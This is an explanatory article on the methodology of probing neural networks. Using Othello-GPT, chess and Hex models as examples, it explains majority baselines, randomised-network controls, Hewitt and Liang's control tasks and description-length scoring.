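# Controls and data preparation when probing neural networks trained on games and other structured data

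## What a probe measures, with Othello as the example

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers, and the numbers those layers compute for a given input are its activations. A list of 512 activations does not show which of them, if any, carry a fact such as the colour of a disc on a board. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one chosen fact from the activations. If the probe does well on examples outside its training data, the fact is recoverable from the activations, and researchers have often concluded that the network represents it. A high score does not prove this on its own, because the input, the probe, the labels or a flaw in the data can also produce one.

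Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to 2015, when Arne Köhn and, separately, Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that stand for words). A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation network, and Alain and Bengio proposed the idea for image networks. Probing was attractive because these systems were opaque. A translation network trained end to end has no separate syntax component to inspect, but researchers could use a classifier to look for syntax in its activations. Belinkov also notes that early users interpreted their results loosely. They treated a good score as a measure of the "quality" of the activations, or of how "readable" or "extractable" a fact was, often without defining these words. A more recent survey,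 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), by Barez, Wu and colleagues, interprets accuracy more narrowly. High accuracy means that the fact is decodable, which is a claim about correlation, and low accuracy may only mean that the probe was too weak.

Most early probing work studied language, where the labels usually come from human annotators. In board games, a short program can replay the moves and give the exact contents of every square, so the labels contain no errors and take almost no effort to produce.

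### Layers, activations and two kinds of probe

The network behind most of the Othello results is a transformer, the architecture also used in large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens, here moves, and looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each one. Each layer then adds to the vector at every place in the sequence. An attention step brings in information from earlier places, and a small feed-forward network transforms what is already there. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the latest place into a score for each possible next move. Attention uses no information from later moves, so the vector at move 20 depends only on the first 20 moves.

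Write x for the vector at one move after one layer. A linear probe for one square of the board computes

softmax(Wx)

where W holds three rows of 512 weights, one row each for "black", "white" and "empty". Multiplying W by x gives three weighted sums of the activations. The softmax function exponentiates the three sums and divides each by their total, which makes them probabilities, and the label with the largest probability is the prediction. A full board needs 64 such matrices, or 98,304 weights.

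A nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer in between:

softmax(W1 ReLU(W2 x))

W2 turns the 512 activations into some chosen number of hidden values, ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, and W1 turns the results into three scores. The hidden layer matters because a weighted sum of the activations cannot capture some facts. Suppose that a square is black exactly when two activations, a and b, have the same sign. No choice of weights on a and b separates the black cases from the others. Four hidden units are enough to separate them, because they can compute the absolute values of a + b and a − b, and the first is larger than the second exactly when the signs agree. A nonlinear probe can therefore find facts that a linear one misses, but it can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network.

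To train a probe, the researcher runs the network on many games, stores the activations, pairs them with the correct labels and adjusts only the probe's weights, not the network's. Belinkov writes the resulting score as a function of the probe, the network and the data each was trained on, so a change in any of these can change the score.

### Othello and Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game played on an 8 × 8 board. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, the game starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line between it and another disc of the player's colour. All discs outflanked in this way flip to the player's colour. Discs never leave the board or change squares. Since 4 of the 64 squares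 are filled at the start, a game lasts at most 60 moves, and it ends early if neither player can move.

Flips make the board state (what stands on every square after a given sequence of moves) hard to read off the move list. In the federation's sample game, Black opens on C4, which flips the white disc on D4. White answers on C3 and flips the same disc back. D4 has changed colour twice in two moves, but it does not appear in the move list, "C4, C3". It is much easier to tell whether a square is empty, since outside the centre that depends only on whether someone has played there.

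A player must pass when no move would flip a disc, and may not pass otherwise. After a pass, the same colour moves twice in a row, so you can no longer tell whose turn it is from whether the move count is odd or even.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on such games and named it Othello-GPT. It has 8 layers, 8 attention heads in each layer and vectors of width 512. Its vocabulary is 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, with no word for a pass. The network received only move sequences, without the board, the rules or any information about which squares are adjacent, such as C3 and C4. Its only training task was to predict the next move.

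Li and colleagues trained versions of the Othello network on two datasets. The championship dataset combines two online collections of 7,605 and 132,921 games by human players, split at random into 80% for training and 20% for validation. The synthetic dataset has 20 million training games, nearly 180 times as many, and 3,796,010 validation games, with every move chosen at random from the legal ones. On validation games, the synthetic network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To check that the synthetic network had not just memorised games, they trained another on 20 million games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

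Othello-GPT almost always outputs a legal move, so it must use information that correlates with the board. This made it an obvious subject for probes, and recent papers still study it. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) analyses the 25.3-million-parameter network trained on synthetic games, and *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the set-up to variants of the rules.

### What "always empty" scores

Suppose a probe classifies the contents of a square correctly 75% of the time. Guessing at random among the three possible labels would score 33%, but this is too low a standard for judging the probe because the labels are not equally common. A classifier that always gives the most common label would score higher than 33% without using the activations, and its accuracy is called the majority baseline.

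For Othello, the accuracy of always guessing "empty" can be calculated by hand. After t moves there are 4 + t discs on the board, so 60 − t of the 64 squares are empty. The network makes its predictions after moves 1 to 59, since there is nothing left to predict after move 60. Over these positions, the number of empty squares falls from 59 to 1, which adds up to 1,770 out of 59 × 64 = 3,776 squares, or 46.9%. Always guessing "empty" is therefore wrong about 53% of the time.

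The count resolves an inconsistency in the original paper. In the main text, Li and colleagues give an error rate of 52.95% for a probe that always guesses "empty", but in a footnote they give the same guess "a 47% error rate". The count supports the main text, and 47% is actually the accuracy. The 52.95% is slightly below the hand count's 53.1%, as one would expect, because games that end early lack the late positions with few empty squares. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) independently reports a similar chance accuracy, 0.46, on 1,000 random games. Anyone who took the baseline from the footnote would place a probe with 75% accuracy 22 points above guessing, when the true margin is 28.

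The 47% average also hides a large change over the course of a game. "Empty" is correct for 78% of the squares after 10 moves and for 16% after 50. From move 39 on, filled squares outnumber empty ones by more than two to one, so the more common disc colour becomes the better guess. Someone who knows only the move number and switches guesses at that point is right at least 55% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, guessed the most likely label for each square at each move, based on counts from 60,000 training games, and scored 61.8%. A probe can therefore beat the majority baseline by about 15 points without using any information about which moves the players made.

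### Other reasons for a high score

A score well above 62% could have several explanations other than the one researchers usually hope for, that training taught the network to compute the board.

Any network, trained or not, passes on some information about its input. Random weights still give each move its own random vector, and attention still mixes the vectors of earlier moves into later ones. With 512 dimensions and only 60 possible moves, these vectors point in nearly independent directions, so a probe can recover a good deal about which moves were mixed in. Li and colleagues make the same point about their randomised network, where probes did better than chance.

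The probe may also have learned the task itself. Fixed rules determine the board from the moves, so if the activations preserve the moves, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data could learn some of those rules and apply them. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a fact that is encoded in the activations and one that is merely computable from them, and a probe can be accurate in either case. This concern is greatest for nonlinear probes, and the original Othello result came from a nonlinear probe, with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

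Simple features of the input can also account for much of a probe's score. Garg trained classifiers on summaries of the move list, without using Othello-GPT or simulating any flips. Given only the square and the move number, they reached an accuracy of 0.62, in line with the count by Nanda and colleagues. Adding which player had placed a disc on the square, and how recently, raised the accuracy to 0.80. A probe with an accuracy of 0.75 would therefore compare well with the majority baseline but be less accurate than a classifier that doesn't simulate flips.

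Leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the training or selection of a probe, depends on how researchers prepare the data. Li and colleagues randomly split individual pairs of activations and square labels, 80% for training and 20% for validation, without keeping positions from the same game together. A probe tested on move 31 of a game may therefore have trained on moves 30 and 32. Successive positions differ only by one new disc and the discs it flips, so most of their 64 labels are the same.

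Finally, a probe's score depends on the labels the researcher chooses. The same activations can give a poor score under one description of the board and a nearly perfect one under another. Nanda and colleagues found this when they replaced "black" and "white" with the current player's and the opponent's discs. A low score may therefore come from an unsuitable description, and a researcher may get a high score by trying descriptions until one works. Belinkov lists the need to choose the property in advance as one of the basic limits of probing.

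Even when none of these explanations applies, the network may compute a fact that the probe reads correctly but that nothing in the later layers depends on.

### Four answers to "compared with what?"

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Researchers have answered with four comparisons, each guarding against a different problem described above.

Under one view, the evidence is the margin by which a probe on the trained network outscores the same kind of probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Under a second, the probe must fail on arbitrary but consistent labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. Under a third, the probe must outscore the best prediction made from simple input features without the network. Under the most demanding view, only information that the network uses counts, so researchers change the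 activations and check whether the output changes as predicted.

A probe can pass one of these tests and fail another. All four also depend on how researchers first divide the games and label the squares, so a mistake in either step can affect every test.

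## The view that a trained network must beat a randomised one

If a probe scores equally well on a network that has learned nothing, its score is not evidence of learning. Researchers who hold this view run each probing experiment on the trained network, then repeat it on a randomised one with a new probe and the same labels. In their Othello paper, Li and colleagues call this "the key comparison".

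Earlier work on language had shown that probes can score well on networks with random weights. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. The probe scored 96.4% on a trained language model that reads in both directions, and 93.7% and 93.8% on two LSTMs with random weights. Giving every word its most common tag, without using a network, scores 89.9%. The trained network therefore beats this baseline by 6.5 points but the better random network by only 2.6. An untrained LSTM beats the baseline because it still mixes neighbouring words into each vector, which helps the probe distinguish the noun "play" from the verb.

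A few months later, Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, used random networks to represent whole sentences. The usual method was to train an encoder that combines word vectors into one sentence vector. They left three encoders untrained, including an LSTM with random weights, and reported "surprisingly good results" on sentence classification. They used pretrained word vectors, so only the encoders were random. Researchers later asked how much of a network to randomise.

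### The randomised Othello network

Li and colleagues trained probes on three versions of Othello-GPT: one with random weights, one trained on championship games and one trained on synthetic games. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes misclassified after each of the eight layers.

| Layer | Linear, randomised | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, randomised | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
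|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

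Training modestly lowers the error rate of linear probes. Their lowest error rate on the synthetic network is 20.4%, after layer 3, compared with 27.6% at the same layer of the randomised network. Li and colleagues called the improvement marginal and concluded that any internal representation of the board did not have a simple linear form. With nonlinear probes, the gap between the two networks after layer 7 is 24.5 percentage points. Chance variation cannot explain either gap, because no error rate had a standard deviation above 0.1 percentage points when Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

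The nonlinear probe's results on the randomised network also partly address the worry that such a probe might compute the board itself. If it could do so from any activations that preserve the moves, it should have done well on the randomised network too. But the probe's hidden layer lowered the error rate by at most 2.5 points on that network, compared with 20.5 points after layer 7 of the synthetic network. The trained activations must therefore contain something that the random ones lack, or contain it in a form that is much easier to use.

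### Why random weights score above the majority baseline

A probe on an untrained network classifies about 74% of squares correctly, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty". Most of the difference probably comes from identifying which squares are occupied.

Suppose that a probe always knows whether a square is occupied but has to guess the colour of the disc. It makes no mistakes on empty squares and gets half of the occupied ones wrong. About 53% of squares are occupied on average, so its error rate is

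0.53 × 0.5 = 26.5%

This rough calculation is not a figure from Li and colleagues, but it falls within the 25.4% to 28.9% range they measured on the randomised network.

Random weights can preserve occupancy because a probe only has to recover which moves the players made. Suppose a randomised layer only averages the vectors of the t moves so far. Each of the 60 possible moves has a share of 1/t in the average if someone has played it and 0 otherwise. The 60 random vectors are almost certain to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For each move, there is therefore a set of 512 probe weights that returns that move's share and ignores the other 59, and a linear probe only has to find these weights. A real randomised transformer also attends to some moves more than others and passes the result through random feed-forward steps. The linear probes' error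 rate on the randomised network rises with every layer, as expected if each layer blurred the average a little more.

An average does not record the order of moves. It shows that someone has played on C4, but not when, so it does not show who played there, and it gives no direct information about later flips. A probe on such an average would identify the occupied squares but predict their colours little better than chance, as in the calculation.

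The agreement suggests that the explanation is right but does not prove it, because a probe that misread some occupied squares and guessed some colours correctly could have the same total error. Only separate error rates for occupancy and colour would distinguish these possibilities. If the explanation is right, nearly all of the improvement from 26% to 1.7% comes from predicting disc colour better, which depends on who played where and which discs have flipped since.

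Random weights can also produce a convincing picture. Li and colleagues treated the probe weights for each square as a point in space, plotted the points and connected neighbouring squares. For the trained networks, the plot resembled the board's grid. The randomised network gave "a somewhat jumbled version of the board's grid", although nothing in its weights could encode which squares are adjacent. Li and colleagues suggest that the shape may come from correlations between neighbouring squares, which are present in the labels regardless of which network is probed.

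### The same comparison in chess

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human chess games. It then trained linear probes on 10,000 other games to classify each square as empty or as one of six pieces in either colour (13 classes), and tested them on a further 10,000 games.

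The probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly on the 16-layer network and 99.1% on the 8-layer one. On randomised versions of the same networks, they scored 74.7% and 75.0%, so training reduced the error rate from about 25% to less than 1%. Even with 13 classes to choose from, a probe can get most squares right with very little information about the moves, because chess starts with half the board empty, captures add to the empty squares, and many pieces stay where they started for much of the game.

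In a second experiment, Karvonen tested whether the networks estimate the players' strength, which chess organisations and websites express as an Elo rating. Between turns 25 and 35, a probe on a trained network predicted White's rating with an average error of 150 points, but a probe on a randomised network was wrong by only 215. Most of the games came from players rated between 1550 and 1900, so even an uninformed guess near the middle of that range was usually close. Karvonen therefore switched to a task that could show a larger difference, classifying players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. Probes on the trained networks scored 90.5% and 88.6%, and those on the randomised ones 69.3% and 70.2%. In an earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, he had described the randomised network as a "sanity check" and reported a similar gap, 89% against 66%.

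Karvonen could not explain why the skill probes became more accurate in deeper layers of randomised networks. Linear probes on the randomised Othello network became less accurate with depth. Probe accuracy on a randomised network therefore varies by layer, and the direction of the trend depends on the task. A researcher who picks the trained network's best layer should compare it with the randomised network's best layer, or at least with the same layer.

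### Ways to randomise a network

"Random weights" can mean several things, and each version removes something different. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares variants using Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also published the weights from before training.

| Variant | What it keeps | What it removes |
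|---|---|---|
| Weights from before training | The architecture and the initial scale of the weights | Everything that training changed |
| All weights re-drawn at matched scale | The mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | The learned arrangement of the weights |
| Weights re-drawn, embeddings kept | The trained vectors for input and output tokens, and the scale of the other weights | What the layers in between learned |
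| Trained network with noise as input | All trained weights | Any fixed link between a token and its vector |

Matched scale matters because training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement. A freshly initialised network may differ from a trained one simply because its activations grow at a different rate from layer to layer. On the measures Heap and colleagues studied, the two variants with matched scale resembled the trained network more closely than the freshly initialised one did. The freshly initialised network, which is the easiest control to obtain, may therefore also be the easiest to beat.

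Whether the randomised network should keep the trained embeddings depends on the claim being tested. A test of whether training as a whole taught the network about the board should randomise everything, but a test of whether the layers compute the board should keep the trained embeddings, so that information already in them isn't attributed to the layers.

The last variant keeps the trained network but draws a new random vector each time a token occurs, so that no token has a consistent meaning. Any method that still finds meaningful structure here is itself faulty, and Heap and colleagues expected their scores to fall to chance.

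Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, suggest finer controls, such as re-initialising a single block of layers or using a checkpoint from partway through training to see whether a fact appears early or late in training. They also list random rotations of the activations. These can test claims about individual activations, but not a linear probe's accuracy, because a probe trained on the rotated activations can undo the rotation and score the same.

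### Methods that random networks pass

The comparison with randomised networks has caused the most trouble for sparse autoencoders, a method related to probing. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to express each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents.

Heap and colleagues trained such autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it based on the texts that activated it most. A language model then used the description to judge whether the right words were highlighted in a set of examples. On the largest model, the scores for the trained network and its randomised versions overlapped, while the version with noise as input stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised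 networks was wider for small models. The autoencoders also often reconstructed the activations of trained and randomised networks similarly well.

Another measure did distinguish the trained network from the randomised ones. In the trained network, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, and one picked out phrases about economic development. In the randomised networks, most features responded to only one word or a few, such as "small" or "tasks". Such features score highly because they are easy to describe, but they only reflect which words are in the input.

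Heap and colleagues offer a possible reason, which resembles the argument about averaged move vectors in Othello. Suppose the input is x = Dz plus some noise, where the columns of D are feature vectors and z is a sparse vector of coefficients. A random weight matrix W turns x into Wx = (WD)z plus transformed noise. This changes the feature vectors but not z, so an autoencoder can recover z even if the network has learned nothing. They also found signs that random layers can make the activations sparser than the input, but did not determine which effect matters more.

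Board games may be an easier case. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) scored autoencoders against facts that a program can check. For chess, they used 768 facts, one for each combination of square, piece and colour, and averaged the scores of the features that best detected each one. According to Heap and colleagues, this work found far more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones, but they warn against carrying the result over to text, where many concepts correspond to a rare word and are therefore already sparse in the input. By contrast, no single token in a list of chess moves corresponds to a knight fork.

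The tool used to read the network can also be randomised. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether a probe could recognise a concept from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing one attribute of a fact, such as the country of a city, without changing others.

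The match is less striking because the "random" version that came closest overall was only partly random. Its feature vectors could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A unit vector at that limit still has a component of length 0.6 in a direction set by training, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In more than 2,000 dimensions, this leaves plenty of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the feature vectors completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variance that the autoencoder could reconstruct fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Only the concept test score stayed about the same, with the frozen and fully trained versions both scoring 0.70 at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues argue that with more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The same risk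 applies when searching many layers, neurons or features for the best probe score. They present their results as a criticism of the metrics and not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### How many randomised networks?

Méloux and colleagues argue that a probing result is a statistical inference, and that researchers should test it against an explicit alternative hypothesis about how it could have arisen. They prefer the hypothesis that the network performs a random computation on the same input to the hypothesis that the probe is guessing at random, since a probe can beat random guessing with almost any activations. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it ran a very large number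 of statistical tests without correcting for this.

They turn this alternative into a standard test. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on B networks, each with its own random weights, and counts the number k that score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 randomised networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under 0.05. With only one, p cannot fall below 0.5, however large the gap. Few people would doubt a gap of 24 points for that reason, but a gap of two or three points needs more than one randomised network. The extra networks take fairly little compute because they don't have to be trained.

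Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. In the first, probes on BERT, a widely used language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer clearly beat random guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the randomised networks. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed the test.

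The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. Here Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. By the end of the network, this had fallen to about 38% with randomised layers and was significantly higher with trained ones. The trained layers did learn something about geography, but much of what a probe finds in them was already present in the embeddings. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings as well, all of it would have seemed to come from the layers.

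### What the comparison can and cannot establish

If a probe does clearly better on a trained network than on randomised ones, training has changed the activations in a way that helps the probe. The network still may not compute the fact being probed, because training might only make the input easier to read. For instance, an Othello network could learn to keep a clear record of who played where and how recently, because this helps it predict legal moves, and the probe could then work out from that record which discs were flipped.

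The linear results are consistent with this possibility. On the synthetic network, the best linear probe is right about 79.6% of the time, seven points better than on the randomised network at the same layer. Garg's classifier reached 80% from simple features of the move list, so the linear probe passes the comparison with random weights even though such features are enough to reach its score. The nonlinear probe's error rate of 1.7% is far lower than those features achieve, but comparison with the randomised network alone cannot show how much of the computation happens in the trained network and how much in the probe. Méloux and colleagues treat the step from "a probe can decode this" to "the network computes this" as an error separate from any statistical mistake, and they call the comparison with randomised networks a low bar.

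A network that fails to beat a randomised one may still have learned a great deal. Random weights preserve much of the input, while training often discards whatever the task does not need. Zhang and Bowman also probed LSTMs trained on skip-thought, the task of predicting a neighbouring sentence from a given one. These trained LSTMs scored below the untrained networks on parts of speech, and in one case the top layer fell to 44.3%. On a more detailed grammatical labelling, a trained language model that read only from left to right scored 83.5% at its best layer, against 85.4% for random weights. Méloux and colleagues likewise caution that the BERT layers that failed their test still contain information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

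A small margin over a randomised network can be misleading. Li and colleagues concluded that the board had no simple linear form, but Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs and showed that the linear margin had been small because of the labels, not because of what the network had learned.

Finally, the margin depends on the strength of the probe. If a randomised network preserves the moves and their order, even faintly, a probe powerful enough to learn the rules could score close to 100% on it, leaving almost no margin even for a trained network that computes the board perfectly. If the probe is too weak, the margin can be small because neither network's activations are in a form the probe can use. The comparison is informative only between these extremes, and it does not measure how much of the task the probe could have learned by itself.

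## The view that a good probe must fail on arbitrary labels

Under this view, a good probe predicts the real labels well and arbitrary labels badly. Arbitrary labels test what the probe can learn by itself, because the network has no reason to encode them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed labels that are arbitrary but consistent, so that a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which input. A probe that does this well could also have memorised much of the real task, so a high score on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

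### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang worked with language, where the same words recur in many sentences. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun", to each word in a sentence. They built the matching control task in four steps:

1. Keep the activations and the list of possible tags from the real task.
2. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random. Hewitt and Liang drew common tags more often than rare ones, to match the real data.
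3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, in both the training and the test sentences, whatever its context.
4. Train a new probe of the same kind on these tags and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.

The word "play", for instance, might be randomly assigned the adverb tag, which it then has in both "a play" and "they play". To label it correctly, the probe has to recognise the word from its activations and recall its tag. The probe can only guess the tag of a word that never occurred in training, so the share of test words that also occur in training limits its accuracy.

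Hewitt and Liang then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They also built a control for a task without a fixed list of labels, where the probe must find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For this control, they randomly chose whether each distinct word would always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

### Similar accuracy, different selectivity

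Hewitt and Liang tested their probes on ELMo, a two-layer LSTM language model. The table gives the results, in percent, for part-of-speech tagging on the first layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to 10 weighted sums | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
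| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe improves its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the arbitrary ones. The small gain on the real tags may come from the probe's greater capacity rather than from anything nonlinear in ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers accuracy on the real task, so most of the larger probe's capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but here selectivity fell slightly with it, from 4.5 to 4.1.

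The probes also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the correct tag for "Systems" is singular proper noun, but the nonlinear probe often predicted plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that its hidden layer combined the plural ending with the fact that the word is part of a name. If so, the probe constructed this category itself instead of reading it from ELMo's representations.

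A nonlinear probe is sometimes the better choice. On the grammatical dependency task, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for the closest equivalent of a linear probe. The nonlinear probe scored even higher on the control task, at 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative. But some nonlinear probes remained more accurate after Hewitt and Liang tuned all of them for selectivity. They concluded that a nonlinear probe can be justified when a linear one misses part of the information. In Othello, a researcher who accepted only linear probes would have missed most of what Li and colleagues found with black and white labels.

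Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, which suggests that the first represents parts of speech slightly better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control accuracies of 71.2% for the first layer and 65.2% for the second, so memorising tags for individual words was harder from the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe did better on the first layer because that layer is closer to ELMo's input word vectors, which made the words easier to identify.

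They also compared ELMo with an LSTM that had random weights but used ELMo's trained word vectors. The linear probe scored 96.3% on this network, 0.3 points lower than on ELMo's second layer. Its selectivity on the random network was only 20.6, which implies a control accuracy of 75.7%. Individual words were therefore much easier to recognise from the random network than from ELMo's second layer, yet the probe did no better on the real tags. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the second layer must have relied on something other than word identity. By the standard of the previous view, the 0.3-point gap would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

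### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Hewitt and Liang also found that training part-of-speech probes on fewer sentences made them more selective. A probe can learn a regular pattern from a small sample, but it has to see each arbitrary pairing at least once. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) used a score that reflects this difference. They measured how many bits it takes to transmit all the labels to someone who already has the activations, rather than how accurate a fully trained probe is.

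If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to transmit it. A label with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a label that the probe is certain of costs nothing. The sender and receiver could agree on a trained probe in advance, but then the cost of describing the probe would be missing from the total. The online code, one of two methods that Voita and Titov used, avoids this by having both sides train the probe as the labels arrive. The sender divides the n examples into blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to n, and transmits the first block without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. The total length is

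L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ)

where K is the number of possible labels, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, and the inner sum covers the examples j in the block that follows. A probe that needs a lot of data makes poor predictions for the early blocks, which adds to the total.

Suppose there are 32 examples, each with one of four possible labels. Without a probe, each label takes two bits to encode, or 64 bits in all. The table compares a real task with an arbitrary one, using invented probabilities for the correct label.

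| Labels in block | Labels already sent | Real task | Arbitrary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 8 bits (no probe) | 8 bits (no probe) |
| 4 | 4 | 4 bits (p = 0.50) | 8 bits (p = 0.25) |
| 8 | 8 | 2 bits (p = 0.84) | 8 bits (p = 0.50) |
| 16 | 16 | 4 bits (p = 0.84) | 4 bits (p = 0.84) |
| **Total** | | **18 bits** | **28 bits** |

By the last block, the two probes are equally good, so comparing their accuracy there could give a selectivity of zero. Their code lengths still differ by 10 bits because the probe took longer to learn the arbitrary labels. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) cites Voita and Titov as finding that description length gives more stable results than accuracy.

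A code length still has to be compared with a baseline, because labels that follow a simple pattern in the input have a short code on almost any activations that preserve the input, including those of a randomised network. The total code length also depends on the number of examples. A program can easily label millions of board positions. With that many, the last few blocks contain most of the labels, so the extra bits needed for the early blocks add little to the average code length per label.

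### What to randomise in a game

The recipe for language depends on words that recur, and board games have no obvious equivalent. If a researcher assigned a random label to each complete position, hardly any position from later in a game would occur in both the training and the test data. Control accuracy would then be close to chance for every probe, however much the probe could memorise.

Using moves as the equivalent of words creates the opposite problem. Suppose a researcher gives each of Othello-GPT's 60 moves a random label and trains a probe to predict the label of the latest move. If the 60 move vectors are linearly independent, a linear probe could score close to 100% on the early layers, where the latest move is still easy to read. The control is harder in language because a large text contains many thousands of distinct words, far more than the number of activations in each vector.

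Researchers working with structured data have therefore randomised other things, mainly the arrangement of the board or the pairing of inputs with labels.

### Shuffling the cells of a Hex board

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect their two sides of the board with an unbroken chain. Lovering and colleagues studied an AlphaZero network that learned Hex on a 9 × 9 board by playing against itself with the help of a search algorithm. They probed it for nine patterns that Hex players learn, such as the bridge, in which two pieces can connect through either of two empty cells. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other.

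Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each pattern, and in the negative examples they scattered the pieces that would have formed it. They then trained a linear probe on each layer to tell whether the pattern was present. For the control, they rearranged the cells at random, using the same rearrangement on every board. They fed the shuffled boards to the network and trained new probes to predict the original labels. A board that had contained a bridge kept the label "bridge", even though its pieces no longer formed one. They reported selectivity as the accuracy on normal boards minus the accuracy on shuffled ones.

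Their probes start at layer 0, the raw board, where the shuffle makes no difference to a linear probe. Take a board with three cells, written as (1, 0, 1), and a probe with weights (2, −1, 3). Its score is 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. If the shuffle moves the first cell to third place, the second to first and the third to second, the board becomes (0, 1, 1). Moving the weights in the same way gives (−1, 3, 2), and the score is again 0 + 3 + 2 = 5. In general, if h is the board, w the weights and P the matrix that carries out the shuffle,

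(Pw) · (Ph) = w · h

Every probe on the normal boards thus has an equally good counterpart on the shuffled boards. Training can find this counterpart just as easily, because the usual penalties on large weights do not depend on the order of the weights. Selectivity on the raw board is therefore zero, apart from chance variation in training, even if a linear probe can detect the pattern there perfectly.

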